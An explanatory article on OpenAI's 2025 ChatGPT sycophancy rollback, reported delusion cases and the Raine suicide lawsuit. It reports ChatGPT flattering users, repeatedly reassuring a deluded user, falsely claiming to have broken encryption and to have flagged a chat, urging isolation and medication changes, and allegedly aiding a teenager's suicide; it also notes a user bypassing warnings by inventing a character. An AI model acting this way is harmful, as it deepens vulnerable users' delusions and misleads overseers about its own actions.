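# The 2025 pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT and mental health, and Andrea Vallone's work there

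## Andrea Vallone's team and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

The artificial intelligence company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. By April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, and a growing number asked it for deeply personal advice. Over the following months the company came under pressure over these conversations. Some users reported delusions, several families sued after suicides, and the US Senate held hearings. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in mental distress and people showing emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to harm their relationships, duties or wellbeing.

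In an early public failure in the last week of April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

### Vallone at OpenAI

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A model policy is a set of rules for how a model should respond in sensitive situations. Before a model can be trained to reply well to a user who writes to it for hours every night, for example, someone has to decide what a good reply is. The Decoder also says Vallone contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

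Field (2026), in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, a report for The Verge, adds a technique called rule-based rewards to the list of her work. The technique shows how a written policy gets into a model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions a human grader would need. For a request the model should refuse outright, the grader might give 7 points to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help, take off a point for each fault such as judgemental language, and give 1 point to any reply that contains the forbidden content. The method breaks such rules into simple statements about a reply, fits a scoring function to them, and combines that score with a separate one for helpfulness. Training uses the combined score as a reward signal, which makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

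In a LinkedIn statement that Field quotes, Vallone wrote that during her last year at the company she had led research on how models should respond to "signs of emotional over-reliance or early indications of mental health distress". She said the question had "almost no established precedents".

In November 2025, WIRED reported that Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of the year; Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relayed the story. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic, a rival that makes the chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, her new team studies the risks of AI models, looks for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless, and works on Claude's persona. She reports to Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left and publicly complained that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. It is unclear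 whether Vallone left over a similar disagreement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists her among several people who had recently left and links "several of those departures" to disputes over resources and research priorities, but does not say that hers was one of them.

OpenAI's two public explanations of the April update name no employees, so Vallone's part in it, if any, is also unknown. The explanations do mention her field of research.

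### How OpenAI trains and reviews an update

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. It is the longer of the company's two explanations and the source for most of what follows. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one candidate model.

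Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI first fine-tunes it on example replies written by humans or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning over many rounds. In each round, the model produces several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The model's final behavior depends as much on the weight given to each signal as on the signals themselves.

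The candidate then goes through review. In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of test prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it at length to form an impression, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations follow, some of which can block a launch. In April 2025 the blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, although OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the product.

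A process like this focuses mainly on users who want to do harm, and it had far fewer ways to catch a model failing ordinary users.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It had expected a subtle change and made no announcement. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the 27th they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, as a stopgap that was quick to apply because it needed no retraining. On Monday the 28th they started returning everyone to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

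By then examples were all over social media. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, cited a Reddit post in which a user had proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius". It praised the user's "incredible instinct" in planning production, safety and marketing, and told the user that the real product was "a feeling". According to the post's title, the chatbot also recommended investing $30,000.

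The user in that example was presumably joking, but OpenAI also described more serious problems. Besides flattery, the company listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns. A model that readily praises a silly business plan can do real harm when it agrees just as readily with someone who is frightened, furious or manic.

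### What went wrong in training

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison called that post "relatively thin". The second explanation was more detailed and described a mechanism. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked like an improvement when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

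An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose training uses only two signals, the primary one and one for user approval, and rates a reply by their weighted average. A candid reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Everything now depends on the weights:

| Weight on primary signal / user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
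|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The primary signal scores the candid reply higher in every row, but the flattering reply wins overall once user approval carries more than two sevenths of the weight, or about 0.29. The middle rows also show why testing changes one at a time can mislead. If the primary signal starts with a weight of 0.9 and approval with 0.1, and two changes each shift a tenth of the weight to approval, either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, at 0.72 to 0.66. Both together put the flattering reply slightly ahead, and reinforcement learning will then push the model towards flattery for as long as training lasts.

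OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores, and it called the diagnosis an "early assessment". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on thumbs ratings before, despite collecting them for years. But in its explanation of 29 April, OpenAI mentioned such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the April signal may have been a new use of data that already played some role. The company was more tentative about memory, saying it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

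The diagnosis explains the jump in sycophancy between two versions of GPT-4o, but not the origin of the sycophancy that the primary signal had been holding back. Later research on open models helps here because outsiders can examine their intermediate training stages. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of models from five families. Every base model showed deference to claims in the prompt, before any fine-tuning or feedback. The tendency to drop a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested for social sycophancy, such as validating a user who is in the wrong, and found that fine-tuning on example replies generally added more of it than any other stage.

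If GPT-4o resembles these models, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, removing the thumbs signal would only return ChatGPT to its earlier level of sycophancy. To reduce it further, OpenAI would also need to address the example replies.

### Why the review missed it

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had run sycophancy evaluations for years, according to Gizmodo's summary of a November 2025 New York Times investigation.

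The human testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and several were more worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed this against good offline results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model, and launched it. A week later, the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." In Gizmodo's harsher account, which summarises the Times investigation, the Model Behavior team, which looked after the chatbot's tone, had set up a Slack channel about sycophancy before the release, but the company decided that performance metrics mattered more.

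The A/B test deserved less trust than it got. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up. In the invented example, such a test would measure only the approval score, where flattery wins by 0.9 to 0.4 whatever the weights. A good result was almost guaranteed, yet OpenAI counted it as independent support for the model. The only evidence from another source was the testers' unease.

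OpenAI's most important admission was that it already had research under way on "issues such as mirroring and emotional reliance", but that those efforts "haven't yet become part of the deployment process". So in April 2025 OpenAI employed people who studied how users become dependent on a chatbot, but it could release a new personality to 500 million users without formally taking their findings into account. The company did not say which team did this research. Vallone says she led research on this subject over the following months, and her work would matter to users only to the extent that OpenAI used it in launch decisions.

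### Promised changes and later tests

In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, improve how it measures whether models follow the Model Spec, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase.

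OpenAI published the sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the model's safety document, lists reduced sycophancy among its main advances. On a fixed set of conversations chosen to elicit flattery, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052. In early measurements of real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong that quotes these results, welcomes the drop but warns that training against flattery people notice may leave flattery they don't, which a test built from obvious cases would count as success.

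Emotional reliance became a launch measurement in October 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. These closed at least part of the gap the company had admitted in May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* then reported both offline tests and online measurements. The offline tests use very long conversations, close to a worst case and seeded with bad replies from older models. The online measurements estimate how often problems occur in real use.

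By 2026 the offline tests had become interactive. A second model plays a difficult user over a long exchange, responding to what the chatbot writes. Graders check every reply, whereas the standard tests check only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report results from these interactive tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the latter, Astra improved on its predecessor in all three areas.

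OpenAI did not fulfill its promise about the Model Spec until March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented 596 short test conversations covering every policy section of the document, graded by another model. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe point out that part of the gain reflects changes to the Spec since GPT-4o was trained. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, and there is no separate figure for sycophancy.

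OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, also has no section on sycophancy, surprisingly after April 2025, though it has sections on mental health, factual errors and jailbreaks. Tests for emotional reliance cover some sycophantic behavior, but a chatbot can flatter someone without making them dependent. For example, there is no obvious reason why a reply praising a terrible business plan would fail those tests.

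OpenAI's record on communication is better. The same card documents an incremental update, and its tables compare the May and June versions of the previous model, which is far more information than users got in April 2025. It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever ran the alpha phase.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how firmly a model's behaviour can now block its launch, since the mental health sections of the May and August cards give scores but no threshold. The August release is the most informative case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the previous default to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two new models, so the failure rate on these deliberately hard tests roughly tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies.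 Those experiments looked for harmful replies, which makes them much better evidence than the April 2025 tests of whether users liked the update. Still, OpenAI had promised to be more critical of reassuring metrics when other evidence conflicted with them, and here it relied on the online results and said it would investigate the disparity after launch.

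## Reports of delusions and OpenAI's first policy response, May to August 2025

A month before the April update, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into the emails, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a November New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Within a few months, the press was reporting on such conversations.

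### The press reports

On 13 June 2025 the Times published an article by Kashmir Hill about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories and claims of machine sentience. Its opening, reprinted in the Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), introduces Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. According to the summary of the article in Ha's *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (2025), it also encouraged him to stop taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and he did all of this.

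In July the Wall Street Journal profiled Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism who came to believe through ChatGPT that he had made a major scientific breakthrough and was hospitalized with psychosis. The Online Journalism Awards entry for that reporting uses the increasingly common term "AI psychosis". The press uses this term, which is not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard had already suggested in 2023 that realistic conversations with a chatbot could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

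By November the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem wasn't isolated, but they can't show how common it is, partly because of how they reached reporters. Hill said ChatGPT itself had repeatedly told distressed users to email her, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*.

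### Allan Brooks

The most detailed public case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. He gave the Times his full chat history, and Hill and Dylan Freedman published a reconstruction in August, also available from DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to physics, and he said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, thought this was where ChatGPT shifted from straightforward answers to flattery.

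Around midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. Over 21 days, he spent 300 hours in the conversation, wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply.

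ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence, told him that their theory of numbers that "emerge" over time had valuable uses. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs to break standard encryption, made little progress and then falsely claimed to have succeeded. This made the world's cybersecurity seem to be in danger, so Brooks sent warnings, drafted by ChatGPT, to security professionals and government agencies. One person replied, asking for proof. Everyone else's silence was the best evidence Brooks had that the theory was worthless, but ChatGPT attributed it to the seriousness of the findings and said that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

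By then, Brooks was skipping meals and staying up late. Still puzzled by the silence, he described the work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which called the chance that it was true "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

When Brooks reported this to OpenAI, the company first sent formulaic replies, then acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript and found that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to the company. Brooks joined a support group for people with similar experiences and later sued OpenAI.

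### OpenAI's decisions before and after April

Brooks asked about pi a week after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so that update can't have caused what followed. The likely explanation, from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, is that OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also too flattering. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

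OpenAI's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in users like Brooks. This is harder to excuse because OpenAI staff had debated the subject since 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on an OpenAI model, became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

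### How a conversation might feed a delusion

The proposed mechanism starts with ChatGPT agreeing with the user. Suppose Brooks is at first 1% confident that his theory is a breakthrough, and assumes ChatGPT is twice as likely to reassure him if the theory is sound as if it is nonsense. By Bayes' rule, each reassuring reply then doubles the odds, from 1:99 at the start to 32:99 (24%) after five replies and 1,024:99 (91%) after ten. His reasoning is valid except for the assumption about ChatGPT. If it would reassure him whether or not the theory was sound, its replies are not evidence for the theory, and his confidence should still be 1%.

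The numbers are invented, but Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model along similar lines in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their model, sycophancy can draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral. They also found that a chatbot that states only true things can still mislead by picking the truths a user wants to hear.

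Memory may carry the effect from one chat to the next. In February 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats by default. A user who opens a new chat for a fresh opinion may therefore get one shaped by the old conversation.

Long conversations also make a chatbot more likely to go along with a delusion, because a language model continues the text in front of it. Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors. After days of dialogue about an earth-shattering discovery, advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend wouldn't fit the scene. The Times tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's chat and asking for the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had dismissed the same theory when Brooks presented it from scratch. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so a model can go along with a delusion with far less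 than a million words of context.

The last step is isolation, which removes the people who might object. Torres cut off his family and friends on ChatGPT's advice. But Brooks kept talking to his friends for much of the three weeks, and several of them came to believe in the theory too. Isolation probably makes a spiral harder to escape, but Brooks's case suggests that it isn't needed to start one.

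### Testing the mechanism

The best evidence on chatbots' agreement with users comes from real transcripts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label the messages. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats where the model was known or could be estimated. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as otherwise. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already deep in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

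*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted two statistical models to these transcripts, one in which the user's delusional messages affect the chatbot and one in which the chatbot also affects the user. The two-way model fitted much better (a likelihood ratio of 2,988 for three extra parameters). This is consistent with a feedback loop, though a good fit to observed chats is weaker evidence than an experiment.

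Researchers can test the chatbot's side by experiment. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 harmed users to different models and scored each model's next reply. The models did worse with longer histories. With 350 extra earlier messages, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The study did not test memory across chats, so that step of the mechanism rests on Toner's reasoning and on a rise in reported cases around the time OpenAI introduced the feature.

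OpenAI had data relevant to isolation before any of these cases became public. In March 2025 it and the MIT Media Lab released two linked papers on emotional use of ChatGPT. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and a survey that received 4,076 responses. Most people's conversations had little emotional content, while a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

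The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial in which 981 people used GPT-4o daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics, making nine groups. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

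A bigger limitation here is how little participants used ChatGPT. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with a maximum of 27.65, whereas Brooks averaged more than 14 hours. The trial also measured loneliness and dependence but not delusions, so it supports concern about emotional reliance and provides almost no evidence about "AI psychosis".

### Cause, coincidence or existing illness

On the day Hill's June article appeared, the technology writer Gruber (2025) objected that the article gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but none that it had caused them. Clinical writers make a similar point. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, warns that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. With hundreds of millions of users, some people will become psychotic while using ChatGPT however it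 responds. Mania can itself make someone talk for hours every night. Carlbring and Andersson also point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people's delusions have always drawn on current technology, including radio and television.

Brooks's case was hard to assess even with a full transcript. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional.

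In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in three. In most of the other seven, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots without harm.

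The count is probably too low, because it depends on clinicians asking about chatbots and writing down the answers. The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release, but ChatGPT's user base was also growing quickly, so the count is weak evidence about that model in particular.

The best reply to the sceptics is that making an illness worse is also a harm. Vasan called ChatGPT an accelerant that turned a "little spark" into a "full-blown fire". A chatbot can also answer a user who asks whether a delusion is true, which a television can't do for a viewer who thinks the newsreader is sending secret messages. Brooks kept raising doubts that might have led him out of his false belief, but ChatGPT kept talking him out of them. There is a fairly strong case that chatbots can deepen delusions, but only a weak one that they often produce psychosis in healthy people. Nobody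 has a good estimate of how many people are affected.

### "What we're optimizing ChatGPT for"

OpenAI published its first policy response, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, on 4 August 2025, four days before the Times article on Brooks. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, though it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

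The post admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to notice when a user was delusional or emotionally dependent. OpenAI called such failures rare but gave no figures until October. It announced three changes:

- ChatGPT would show reminders to take a break during long sessions, starting that day.
- It would soon stop giving verdicts on high-stakes personal decisions. Asked "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", it should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons.
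- OpenAI was developing tools to detect distress and point people to evidence-based resources.

More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped write scoring guides for long conversations, and OpenAI was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.

Andrea Vallone defended the same measure of success in the August Times article. She said OpenAI optimises for retention, not engagement, so it wants people to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. The two measures do differ, but retention is a poor safeguard against sycophancy. In the A/B test of the April update, users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. Brooks also kept coming back, and when he hit the limits of the free version in the first week, he upgraded to a $20-a-month subscription. He would have counted as a success by OpenAI's measure. The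 AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in Hill's June article, saying that a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" to a company (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

Moore and colleagues argued that, whatever companies intend, every participant in their study of chat logs had encountered conversational tactics associated with much longer chats. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, complained that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

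The break reminders were also mild. Vasan wanted companies to interrupt overly long conversations, suggest sleep and remind users that the chatbot is not a superhuman intelligence. OpenAI used a pop-up to ask users whether it was a good time for a break, with a button marked "Keep chatting". This might help someone who has lost track of time, but it seems less likely to help Brooks, who thought he was averting a global emergency. The planned changes to the model's replies mattered more for people like him.

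### The dispute over GPT-4o

Three days after the post, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in place of GPT-4o. Many users protested because they found the new model colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The users' case shouldn't be dismissed as a symptom of illness. Most people attached to a chatbot aren't delusional, and during the Replika debate some OpenAI employees had already argued that adults should be free to do what they want. Losing a companion can also hurt. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users said they needed their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. The MIT trial gives the users' case some support too. For a given amount of use, people who used the engaging voice version of GPT-4o were less lonely and less dependent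 than people who used text, although the trial took place before the sycophantic updates of 2025.

The evidence on safety, however, favours GPT-4o's successors. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. The older GPT-4 Turbo, at 32.3%, also did better than GPT-4o. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, since it had written most of the conversations being replayed and was in effect continuing its own work. But when Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in October 2025, Vasan said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

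The two sides are partly describing the same people. All 19 users in the chat-log study had formed a strong bond with their chatbot, and many of them feared that its developer would erase it. Keeping GPT-4o prolongs the risk to such users, but removing it can seem to confirm their fear. That is an argument for withdrawing such a model carefully, with help for the most attached users, rather than keeping it indefinitely.

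OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give users a friendlier ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and it let users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

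## Raine v. OpenAI and the lawsuits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it soon withdrew. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, later found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. Dozens of other people have since filed their own lawsuits.

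### The Raines' claims

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, included excerpts from Adam's chats in their *Complaint* (2025). According to it, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after two bereavements, and in December he mentioned suicide. The Raines allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in, and offered to draft a suicide note. When Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

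The Raines bring seven claims. Four concern product safety. They allege a design defect (a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous) and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the family must show that the defect existed and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. The other three claims are a breach of California's unfair competition law, wrongful death (for the parents' own loss) and a survival action (for claims Adam could have brought himself). The family wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

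The family's lawyers argue that GPT-4o validated almost anything Adam wrote, in humanlike language such as "I understand". Its memory, which OpenAI had switched on by default, tailored the replies to what he had revealed about himself. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of sycophancy, but that admission was about the late April update, which Adam never used. The late March version was also too flattering and may have affected his last two weeks, though most of his conversations came earlier.

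Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended a conversation. The Raines contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce a whole copyrighted book. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last image Adam sent a self-harm risk of 0%. If both allegations are true, OpenAI's tools missed the most urgent message, and the company did too little about the hundreds they caught.

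### Did OpenAI loosen its rules?

In October 2025 the Raines added a more serious allegation, that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its model policy on suicide and self-harm before Adam died. The family is suing the employees it holds responsible as unnamed "John Does". Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* quotes three versions of the policy, and the quoted passages only partly support the allegation.

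OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines called for refusing requests for inappropriate content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". This included self-harm content, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The Raines describe this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the definition doesn't obviously include a teenager saying that life feels meaningless.

On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec. On mental health topics, the assistant had to let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". That last instruction is the family's best textual evidence. Their claim that OpenAI dropped the refusal rule altogether is harder to accept, because they acknowledge elsewhere in the complaint that the Spec required ChatGPT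 to refuse self-harm requests.

The Raines allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI then took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Self-harm is missing from the February list, and the Spec instead covered it under "Take extra care in risky situations", where the model should "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". It's less clear that OpenAI removed it that day, because the earlier list the family reproduces for comparison dates from 2022. Under the February Spec, the assistant still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but the advice on getting help became softer. The assistant should now "gently encourage users to consider" further support, and only when appropriate.

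OpenAI did move from refusing towards staying in the conversation, but none of the quoted rules allowed ChatGPT to help someone harm themselves. If the chats went as the Raines describe, ChatGPT broke the February rules, which suggests a failure of training or testing at least as much as of policy. The family's lawyers have some evidence of poor testing. They cite the GPT-5 System Card, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt and 73.5% when each test was a conversation. A rule against leaving the conversation is riskier for a model that gets less safe as the conversation goes on.

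The Raines also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after the February change. This is weak evidence, because worsening depression could produce the same increase, and a rule's publication date doesn't show when OpenAI trained the model on it.

A flat refusal isn't clearly safer either, since it may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The family cites an open letter in which clinicians asked that ChatGPT instead immediately say it isn't human and direct the user to someone they trust or a crisis line.

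### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", Insurance Journal (2025) reports, and that he had described reaching out to people who ignored him. They added that he had obtained detailed information from at least one other AI platform and a website about suicide, and had got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a character.

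The company also relied on its terms of use, which it said barred under-18s, prohibited use for suicide or self-harm, and stated that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". It also objected that the family had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", as quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's selection.

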